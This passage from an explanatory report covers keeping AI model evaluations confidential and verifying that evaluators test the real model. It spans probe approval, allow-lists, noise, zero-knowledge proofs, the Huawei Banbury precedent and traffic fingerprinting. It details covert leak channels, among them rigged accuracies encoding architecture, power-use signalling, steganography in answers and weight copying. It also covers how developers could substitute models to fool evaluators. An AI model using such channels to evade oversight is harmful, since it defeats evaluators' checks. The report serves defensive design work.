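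Approved programs therefore need their own limits. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes rules that accompany each program, with one set for its inputs and another for its outputs. For example, a rule could restrict a probe program to one file of statements, so that approving the program would not give it access to everything else on the machine.

### Redacted code and allow-lists

A menu does not help if one side refuses to let the other read its code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact the sensitive parts of its code, provided the redacted parts call only operations on an agreed allow-list.

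They reason that any large program consists of smaller functions, which consist of smaller ones still, until the functions are too elementary to contain trade secrets. A developer may want to hide how its model combines thousands of additions and multiplications, but not the fact that it adds and multiplies. Developers usually write these steps in open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which separate calculation fairly clearly from sending data over a network. If every operation in the hidden code only calculates, and none sends data out or writes it somewhere that another program will send it from, the hidden code as a whole cannot send data out.

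A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list. The other side receives the redacted code and an attestation that the check succeeded, and reviews only the visible code. The evaluator can hide parts of its test in the same way.

This permits a wide range of evaluations, because question sets, probes, steering and fine-tuning all consist mostly of arithmetic. It rules out agents that use outside tools, because they have to send requests over a network. The list has to be chosen carefully. For years, PyTorch's standard function for loading a saved model could run code hidden in the file, so a list that included it would have allowed almost anything. The checker also has to reject code that assembles the name of a function while it runs, which Python allows.

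Even a perfect list of permitted operations controls only where data can go. The rigged probe that releases an accuracy of 0.900 to reveal that a model has 100 layers uses only counting, comparison and division, which any useful list would permit. It passes the number to the visible part of the program, which releases it as agreed, so the probe itself sends nothing over the network.

The developer could use the same trick against the evaluator. Suppose both sides receive the score on the institute's 300 biology questions. Hidden code in the developer's software could search the questions for a particular word and make the model refuse 100 of them if the word appeared. The developer would see the drop in the score and learn that the word was there. An allow-list therefore needs limits on the results and on who receives them.

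In the Gemini test, the allow-list could not cover all of Google's code because some of the operations that run Gemini are proprietary. The code can be broken down into smaller functions only until it reaches these operations, which Google will not show. Listing them would give no assurance, since nobody outside Google has checked what they contain. Other developers will probably have the same problem, because custom operations are a common way to make large models run faster.

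### Practising on a mock model

Some runs serve only to get the program working, and the evaluator can do these on a mock, which is an invented stand-in. In OpenMined's 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues let researchers try any code on the mocks, including code from third parties, and required approval only for the finished program.

If half of the 200 probe runs were only for fixing programming mistakes, moving them to a mock model would cut the approval time from about 90 hours to 45. The evaluator can save more time by practising on a real model with public weights to learn how to build a good probe. It could then submit a single program that tries three kinds of probe on all 100 layers of the secret model and releases only the best accuracy.

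That program could overstate the best probe's accuracy, because the highest score may be partly due to luck. If half of the 1,000 statements are lies, a useless probe has an accuracy of about 0.5, but the best of 300 useless probes would score about 0.545 if their results were independent. The program should therefore choose the best probe on one set of statements and measure its accuracy on another.

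A mock cannot replace trial and error on the secret model. Evaluators cannot learn from a mock whether the secret model's lies are detectable in layer 50, or whether one worked example would make the model reveal an ability it is hiding.

The mock can also reveal the model's architecture, because a realistic stand-in for a probe test needs the right number of layers and the right width. The 2024 trial avoided this by using GPT-2, whose architecture is public, and showed all of it to the outside researcher. A developer could supply a mock with false dimensions, but the evaluator would then have to write code that works for a model of any size. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, which were already the easiest to approve, the parties can name a standard interface instead of using a mock.

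### A language for experiments on internals

An evaluator can study activations without writing an unrestricted program. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to send experiments to a model that someone else hosts. Researchers write the experiment using the NNsight software, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service, runs it on large models.

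NNsight turns the researcher's experiment into a graph, which is a list of operations with arrows showing where each result goes next. Some arrows carry values out of the model while it runs, and others carry changed values back in. The server inserts these steps into the model's computation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and increases three values in one layer, so the model continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

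A reviewer would find such a graph much easier to check than an ordinary program because it shows every operation and every value that will leave. It contains no cycles, so it will finish if each operation does, which avoids the halting problem that Denning and Denning encountered. The parties could decide once which of PyTorch's 217 basic operations to permit, and a machine could then check each new graph in moments.

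Researchers can still run most white-box tests in this language. They can fit probes, steer a model, compute gradients, and even change weights or run training loops, because each user's changes leave the shared original intact. A pilot programme tried the service on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public. NDIF offers no access to closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access to their own models.

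NDIF was built to share expensive computers, so it would need stricter rules to protect a secret model. Before users can send an experiment, they have to download a description of the model's structure, which reveals the architecture. They can also save whole activations, at 3.3 MB per token in the earlier example.

Someone who can both set and save activations can even copy weights. Many parts of a model multiply a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W:

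output = W × x

If the evaluator sets the first input to 1 and all the others to 0, the output is the first column of W. Repeating this for each of the 16,384 inputs reveals all of W. Every step is a legitimate experiment in this language, so the parties have to limit what the evaluator can save as well as what it can do.

Pressure for convenience may also loosen the restrictions. The version of nnsight released in November 2026 lets users write ordinary Python that runs alongside the model. This is convenient for researchers but much harder to check than a graph of known operations, so an evaluation facility would probably have to maintain a stricter version of nnsight. OpenMined's team wants to add this style of experiment to its own system so that an outside researcher can propose a test without seeing the full architecture.

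### Coarser and noisier results

The methods so far leave a gap when results are released. The parties can narrow it by making the results less precise and capping the total number of bits released.

Suppose one probe classifies 871 of 1,000 statements correctly and another classifies 842. The table shows what the evaluator would see at different levels of precision, and the most that a rigged program could leak. The last column assumes the parties allow 40 bits of leakage for the whole investigation.

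| Form of the result | What the evaluator sees | Most bits per run | Most bits in 200 runs | Runs within 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decimals | 0.871 and 0.842 | 9.97 | 1,993 | 4 |
| Two decimals | 0.87 and 0.84 | 6.66 | 1,332 | 6 |
| Nearest 0.05 | 0.85 and 0.85 | 4.39 | 878 | 9 |
| Nearest 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 3.46 | 692 | 11 |
| Above or below 0.8 | Above and above | 1 | 200 | 40 |

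The third decimal is hardly worth releasing. With 1,000 statements, chance alone gives the first accuracy a typical error of

√(0.871 × 0.129 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011

Dropping that digit removes a third of the possible leakage, and the evaluator loses almost no useful information. Further rounding distorts the comparison between the two probes. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 makes them look equally good, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 makes the gap between them look more than three times as large as it is.

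A small program can easily enforce the cap by adding up the bits and stopping at the limit, but choosing the limit is harder. Even a 40-bit cap would let a dishonest evaluator narrow a 50-bit description of the architecture down to about 1,000 possibilities, while an honest evaluator would use up the 40 bits after six runs with results reported to two decimals, which is far too few for a thorough investigation.

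The parties can also add random noise to the program's output, so that a cheating evaluator cannot rely on the exact number. If noise changes the rigged program's output from 0.900 to 0.893, the evaluator would conclude that the model has 107 layers instead of 100. The evaluator could still recover the right number by repeating the message over several runs, so noise slows this kind of leak but doesn't stop it.

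Differential privacy, which Tlaie and Farrell list among the safeguards for outside evaluations, is a way to work out how much noise to add. It requires that replacing any single item in the data changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor:

P(result | original data) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data with one item replaced)

A smaller ε gives better protection but adds more noise. Once the evaluator has fitted the probe, replacing one of the 1,000 test statements can change the accuracy by at most 0.001, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.001 ÷ ε. With ε = 0.1, the average error from this noise is 0.01, about the same as the error already due to chance. If the developer also receives the score, the noise makes it hard for them to learn anything about any one statement.

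Repeated runs use up the protection. By the simplest accounting, the parties add up the ε of every run, so 200 runs at 0.1 come to 20. The factor is then e²⁰, or about 485 million, which guarantees practically nothing. To keep the total at 1, each run would need ε = 0.005 and noise with an average size of

0.001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.2

An accuracy of 0.871 might then appear as 0.67, or as an impossible 1.07. More careful accounting can reduce the error to several percentage points if the parties accept a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

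The developer gains much less from differential privacy, because its secret is the whole model. Replacing one model with another could change the accuracy to anything between 0 and 1. Hiding a change of that size would take 1,000 times as much noise, and the evaluator would learn nothing. Noise therefore protects individual test questions or training examples better than it protects a model.

Limits on results suit any test that ends in a score or a category, but not steering tests in which the evaluator wants to read the answers. AVERI read Gemini's full answers, so the trial with the most valuable secrets did not test a tight limit.

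### People who check what leaves

Secure research facilities for health records and official statistics let approved researchers analyse the records more or less as they like on the facility's computers, but researchers cannot copy anything out themselves. They submit the tables and graphs they want to take away, and trained staff check these for anything that could identify a person. Often a second checker reviews them too.

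A table that shows a single patient with a rare disease in one village clearly risks identifying that patient. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal private information when combined. If one covers all the patients in a hospital and the other covers all but one, subtracting the second from the first reveals the remaining patient's details. Checkers therefore also have to keep track of earlier releases.

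In an AI evaluation, this would mean reviewing one set of findings instead of 200 programs. The evaluator could run any test and report in prose, which would not fit within a limit of a few bits.

The delay from checking results depends on the facility and the material. A simple table may take minutes to read, but waiting for two busy checkers can take days. If every intermediate result needed a check that took one working day, 200 runs in sequence would take most of a year. Checking is practical only if the evaluator can see intermediate results inside the data centre and submits just a few final ones for approval.

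The error rate is harder to establish, because a leak that gets past the checkers usually goes unnoticed. A facility could estimate it by planting known leaks among genuine outputs. Two checkers who each missed 10% of these leaks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the combined rate would probably be higher.

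Neither figure would apply to information deliberately encoded in results. Statistical facilities mainly guard against mistakes by honest researchers, and they can ban anyone who breaks the rules. Even a careful checker has no reason to suspect that an accuracy of 0.900 stands for 100 layers.

It is also unclear who should check the evaluator's report. The developer's staff know best which facts are secret, but they could remove findings that merely embarrass the company and might learn the evaluator's questions from the report. Neutral checkers would need to know both sides' secrets to recognise them. In the closest precedent with large commercial models, Anthropic itself checked METR's report, and its redactions made the conclusions hard to verify.

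### Proofs instead of inspection

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an evaluation, the developer would commit to its weights, run the model on a question and prove that those weights produced the answer. The evaluator would not need to inspect the developer's software or trust its computers, because they could not generate a valid proof for an answer that the weights did not produce.

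Proving a model run was very slow until recently. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time. The figures below come from different hardware.

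| System | Largest model in these tests | Time to make a proof | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion weights | 1 second for about 111 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about 46 minutes to prove the answers to the institute's 300 questions, if each question and its answer fitted into 1,024 tokens. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which helps keep the cost down. Making a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but costs only 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

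Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for short tests. Each proof covers an exact calculation with whole numbers, so the developer must first convert its model, which changes some answers. FlashProve's converted model picks a different next token from the original in 7% to 9% of cases. By default, FlashProve proves only the single token that follows a text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply exactly, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, and recommends Sable for models with public weights.

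Less thorough proofs can be much quicker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking only the values along one path through the network, which takes milliseconds. But each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer who keeps its model secret could not hand out proofs repeatedly.

None of this hides the evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to make the proof. Other kinds of cryptography can compute on encrypted questions, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that they add significant overhead. The evaluator also has to know the model's architecture to know which calculation the proof is about, and the proof doesn't limit what a true answer reveals.

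Proofs of this kind suit tests whose questions the evaluator does not need to reuse. They are not yet a practical way to explore a secret model, because Sable and FlashProve prove ordinary answers, not the results of probes or fine-tuning.

### Free work inside, strict rules at the exit

Most of these methods have problems because an evaluator outside the machine has to receive each result before choosing the next test. If the evaluator's staff work inside a guarded building, they can view all 200 accuracies, the error messages and the steered answers on a screen, and only their conclusion has to leave. If they choose that conclusion from an agreed list of 16 reports, it carries 4 bits, compared with up to 1,993 bits for the accuracies.

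The rules then apply to one small program at the exit. It accepts a number from 1 to 16, sends it to the agreed recipients at a fixed time, and blocks any reports beyond the agreed number. Both sides can read the program in an afternoon, and it stays the same however often the evaluator changes its experiments. Human checkers could review a longer written report before its release, if the developer accepts the extra risk.

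The parties no longer need to approve each program, agree on an allow-list or restrict intermediate results. Running times and error messages matter only if someone outside can observe them. The developer also can't block a test by reviewing code slowly. The evaluator doesn't need to read the developer's software either, because that software has no connection through which to send out the evaluator's questions. However, both sides must wipe or destroy the storage before the developer gets any of it back.

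In exchange, the developer has to trust people again. An inspector who sees the width of a layer in an error message can remember it, regardless of what the exit program allows out. The developer also depends on the guards who search people for memory cards, and on joint control of the site.

The building has to meet a higher standard when the evaluator's code isn't approved first, because programs that nobody has read run next to the unencrypted weights. One of them could send a message out by switching heavy calculations on and off to vary the building's power use. A program that both sides had reviewed would be much less likely to do this. The power filters and shielding therefore have to stop deliberate signals from software that can try a different method every hour.

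## How do evaluators know they have the right model?

Evaluators with free access to a guarded, mutually trusted data centre could still spend a month examining the wrong model. The developer delivers the weights, and the guards cannot tell whether it uses the same ones elsewhere. It might bring an older version, a smaller model, or one trained without the biology papers that make the real one dangerous. Scher and Thiergart concede this weakness. Deeper access to the delivered model does not fix it, because fine-tuning can bring back a hidden ability but not one the model never had.

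A cryptographic commitment does not prove that the evaluator has the right model either, because the developer can commit to the weaker model from the start. The evaluator has to link the model it is testing to either the training run that produced the real model or the servers that run the real model for users, since the developer depends on the real model in both places.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

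British evaluators had a similar problem with telephone equipment. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, to examine the products that Huawei sold to British networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 staff. They needed the same security clearance as intelligence staff and could do their core work only in secure rooms. Huawei owned the centre, but the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired its oversight board, and outside auditors checked every year that the staff could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

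HCSEC's staff read Huawei's source code, but the networks ran binaries, the files that Huawei's build tools produced from source code. To show that a binary came from the code its staff had read, HCSEC had to build its own binary from that code and compare it with Huawei's. The two files did not have to be identical, but someone had to be able to explain every difference.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's head office had sent only part of the source code. Huawei promised the rest in December 2016 and delivered it the following year. When the HCSEC Oversight Board published its 2018 report, it knew of one product that HCSEC could build repeatably, and it expected all the others to follow by mid-2020. Until then, the board could offer only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment.

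A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that no British operator had been able to install the one matching version, the only one HCSEC could vouch for, because it depended on other software that their networks could not provide. Huawei's build process made matching difficult, because its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs and some of its outdated tools could produce different binaries from the same code. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects, but an evaluator who finds a mismatch cannot easily tell careless engineering from fraud.

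The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported matches for eight product builds, but each had taken a special effort, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep it up. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each one. The 2021 report again gives a figure of eight but does not specify whether these were the same builds. It also records Huawei's promise to make all its network products for Britain match from December 2020.

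The public cannot tell whether Huawei kept that promise. The annual report has not been published since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has ended the committee's work. Operators must remove Huawei's technology from public 5G networks by the end of 2027 under an order announced in the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

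Access to the source code was still useful. In 2018 alone, HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults to the operators. But ten years of access by cleared specialists, with the manufacturer's cooperation, produced a proven match for only a handful of products. AI evaluators have one advantage because weights are data that don't have to be built from source code, and a single hash can cover all of them.

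### Comparing hashes

Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) at every stage. The TEE signs a hash of the weights and the code. An inspector compares the signed hashes from the end of training, the evaluation and the servers that answer users. If all three match, the inspector can tell that the model is the same without seeing it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle.

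The weak point is the developer's own data centre, where the developer can tamper with the chips undisturbed. It could steal a signing key using a physical attack like those published in 2025, then report the hash of the tested model while running another. Guards at the evaluation facility cannot prevent this. The comparison also has to cover every server, since a match on one does not show that the others are running the same model.

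A hash of a trillion weights gives away almost nothing about them, but a hash of a small file is less safe. Suppose the developer hashed a separate file describing the basic architecture, which takes up less than 50 bits. Someone who knew the file's format could hash every possible version until one matched. At a billion attempts a second, this would take at most

2⁵⁰ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 million seconds ≈ 13 days

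The developer can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it.

Harmless changes to a model cause more trouble, because they also change its hash. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the outside evaluation and its release. Many also compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run. The "helpful-only" version that evaluators want to test has different weights from the released model by design, so its hash can never match the released model's.

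For such cases, Scher and Thiergart propose a cryptographically secure audit trail, a signed history of every change to the model. It could show that the released model was made from the tested one with only a few changes. Compression is fairly easy to check, because a TEE can repeat the conversion and confirm that it produces the released file. Fine-tuning is harder, because Che and colleagues' experiments showed that even a small amount can greatly change what a model can do. Limiting the number of changes would therefore be a poor substitute for testing the model again.

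### Repeating part of the training run

Matching hashes at evaluation and release show that the two models are the same, but not where they came from. The developer can establish the model's origin by handing over a training transcript, which contains the code, the data in the order of use, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. A guarded facility loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next copy, and checks that the resulting weights match it. The last copy should have the same hash as the model under evaluation.

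How much of the training the facility has to repeat depends on how often the developer saved the weights. For example, if the developer has faked 1% of the segments between saved copies, the evaluator might want a 95% chance of repeating at least one faked segment.

| Segments in the run | Segments to repeat | Share of the training run | Storage at 1 TB per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 260 | 26% | 1,000 TB |
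| 10,000 | About 295 | 3% | 10,000 TB |

If copies of the model are saved more often, the check takes much less computing power but requires ten times the storage. The developer might also fake only one segment of training by switching to a different model partway through, and a random sample would probably miss it. Such a switch should appear as an unusually large jump between one saved copy and the next, which software can look for without repeating any training.

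The developer could also start from a model it had already trained and claim that training began from scratch. Scher and Thiergart therefore want training to begin from random weights that the evaluator can regenerate from an agreed number. They also mention testing how well each saved copy of the model remembers recent training data, which can show whether the model saw that data at the point recorded in the transcript.

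An accurate transcript may still describe a decoy model. A developer could train a modest model honestly, submit its records and use the rest of its chips for the model it cares about. Two further checks make this harder. Chips can save occasional snapshots of their memory during training for comparison with the transcript. The evaluator can also add up all the declared work and check whether enough computing time is left over for another large run.

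This accounting could miss some computation. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations without repeats may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer that falsely claimed such repeats could hide a second run half the size of the first. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be impossible to prove that only one transcript fits the evidence.

This method also works for fine-tuned models, because the developer can add the extra training to the transcript and the facility can repeat it with little compute. But the transcript contains the developer's training methods and data, which an ordinary evaluation does not require, so software should repeat the training without inspectors watching. The comparison needs no human judgement, and its only output can be a yes or no.

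### Testing the released model again

If the model is publicly available, the evaluator can ask it questions through the ordinary interface and compare the answers with those from the model in the secure data centre. This needs no new equipment and no cooperation beyond a customer account.

Similar scores are weak evidence, though. If a model answers 70% of 300 questions correctly in the building, chance alone gives the difference between two such tests a typical size of

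√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

To bring that down to one point, the evaluator would need about 4,200 questions in each test. Comparing the exact wording of the answers is more sensitive if the evaluator can switch off the random choice of tokens. But rounding differences between machines can still change the wording.

The evaluator's choice of questions matters more than their number. The institute in the biological weapons example could not send its secret questions to the developer's servers, and the released model would probably refuse to answer them anyway. On harmless questions, a substitute that lacked only knowledge of the dangerous biology might score as well as the real model. A developer that recognised the evaluator's account could also send the evaluator's requests to the tested model and all other users' requests to a different one.

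An honest update could also shift the scores, and the evaluator could not tell it from a substitution. The method does not work at all for a model that a government or company keeps for its own use.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to check afterwards which model had been answering users. A device would sit on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. It would hash the content of all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the evaluator, while the developer stored the original data. Later, the evaluator would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to deliver the matching data to a guarded facility. The facility would hash the data again to check that the developer had not changed it.

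The facility could then give a recorded question to the tested model, under the same settings, and check whether it gives the recorded answer. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device to expose undeclared work in general and leave this replay to other researchers, but only a replay can link the traffic to a particular model.

The evaluator can learn a lot from a small sample. If 0.1% of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one with 3,200 random requests is

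1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

This holds however much traffic there is, but 0.1% of a large data centre's traffic is a lot. Cankaya and colleagues use the example of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, or 400 million tokens a second in total. Suppose the developer's government reserved a stronger model for 80 officials, who each received 50 tokens a second. Their share would be 0.001% of the total, and the same sample of 3,200 requests would have only a 3% chance of including any of it. Random sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that gives most users an untested model, but poor at detecting a model kept for a few.

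The developer could also hide the stronger model's answers inside the tested model's. A replay has to tolerate small differences caused by rounding, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With the whole data centre in use and every answer under the developer's control, that comes to

400 million tokens × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

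At two bytes per token, this could carry 2.5 million tokens of hidden text every second, or copy out a 1 TB model in under three days. Exact replays would prevent this, and they are becoming more practical. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

A developer could also hide smaller amounts of data in each packet's address information or timing. To prevent this, the device overwrites the unused parts of the address information with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, and sends packets on a fixed schedule. A developer could still send hidden data by faking hardware failures and choosing where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

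All of this assumes the chips have no other connection to the outside, such as a hidden radio or a signal on the power cable. Nobody has tested the complete design yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

### More access, more leaks

The evaluation itself requires the developer to expose one model in one building. But to prove that this is the right model, the developer may also have to let the evaluator's equipment or staff into the data centre it uses for its business.

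| Check | What the developer has to open up | What else could leak | After fine-tuning or an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | A TEE on every server that runs the model | When the developer changes its model | The hashes differ, so the evaluator needs an audit trail or a new test |
| Repeating training | The full training transcript | Training methods and data | The developer adds the new training to the transcript |
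| Testing the released model again | Nothing beyond the public interface | The evaluator's questions | Scores may change for innocent reasons |
| Recording traffic | Every outside cable and an archive of all traffic | Users' conversations | The guarded facility needs every version that answered users |

The traffic archive, which includes whatever users have typed, would be an attractive target for thieves. The developer has to keep it for as long as the evaluator may ask for samples. When a model sends its answer one token at a time, each token travels with about 200 bytes of overhead, so the 200,000 chips in Cankaya and colleagues' example would produce about 7,000 TB a day before compression.

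In the usual arrangement, the recording device also handles this traffic unencrypted, and the evaluator must trust the processor that computes the hashes. To stop that processor from passing on conversations, the developer receives a copy of everything it sends and can recompute each hash. The developer also controls the timing, as in Cankaya's evaluation area.

Taps deeper inside the data centre would provide better evidence, but at greater risk. Baker and colleagues consider devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving each server, or even each chip, and compare them with what the declared program should produce. An evaluator could use these to look for a second model whose answers never leave the building. But the samples could include activations or pieces of the weights, so they would need the same protection as the model. Taps on individual chips would also be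 very difficult to install.

Evaluators could instead go to the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch the developer's own researchers run the tests. This avoids moving the model, but the inspectors would need enough access to be sure which model they were watching, and that access is a security risk. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing facilities, so that inspectors have fewer unrelated secrets to discover.

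A company and an outside evaluator may not need most of these measures. Evaluators with employee-like access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, can ask the company's engineers which model they use, and an employee who knows of a substitution can report it. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection when the parties are states, though a witness may then need asylum.

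No check on a declared data centre can find a model that runs in an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs of a much stronger model in a country's economy or armed forces. They expect two important uses, hacking and developing more AI, to be hard to spot from outside.
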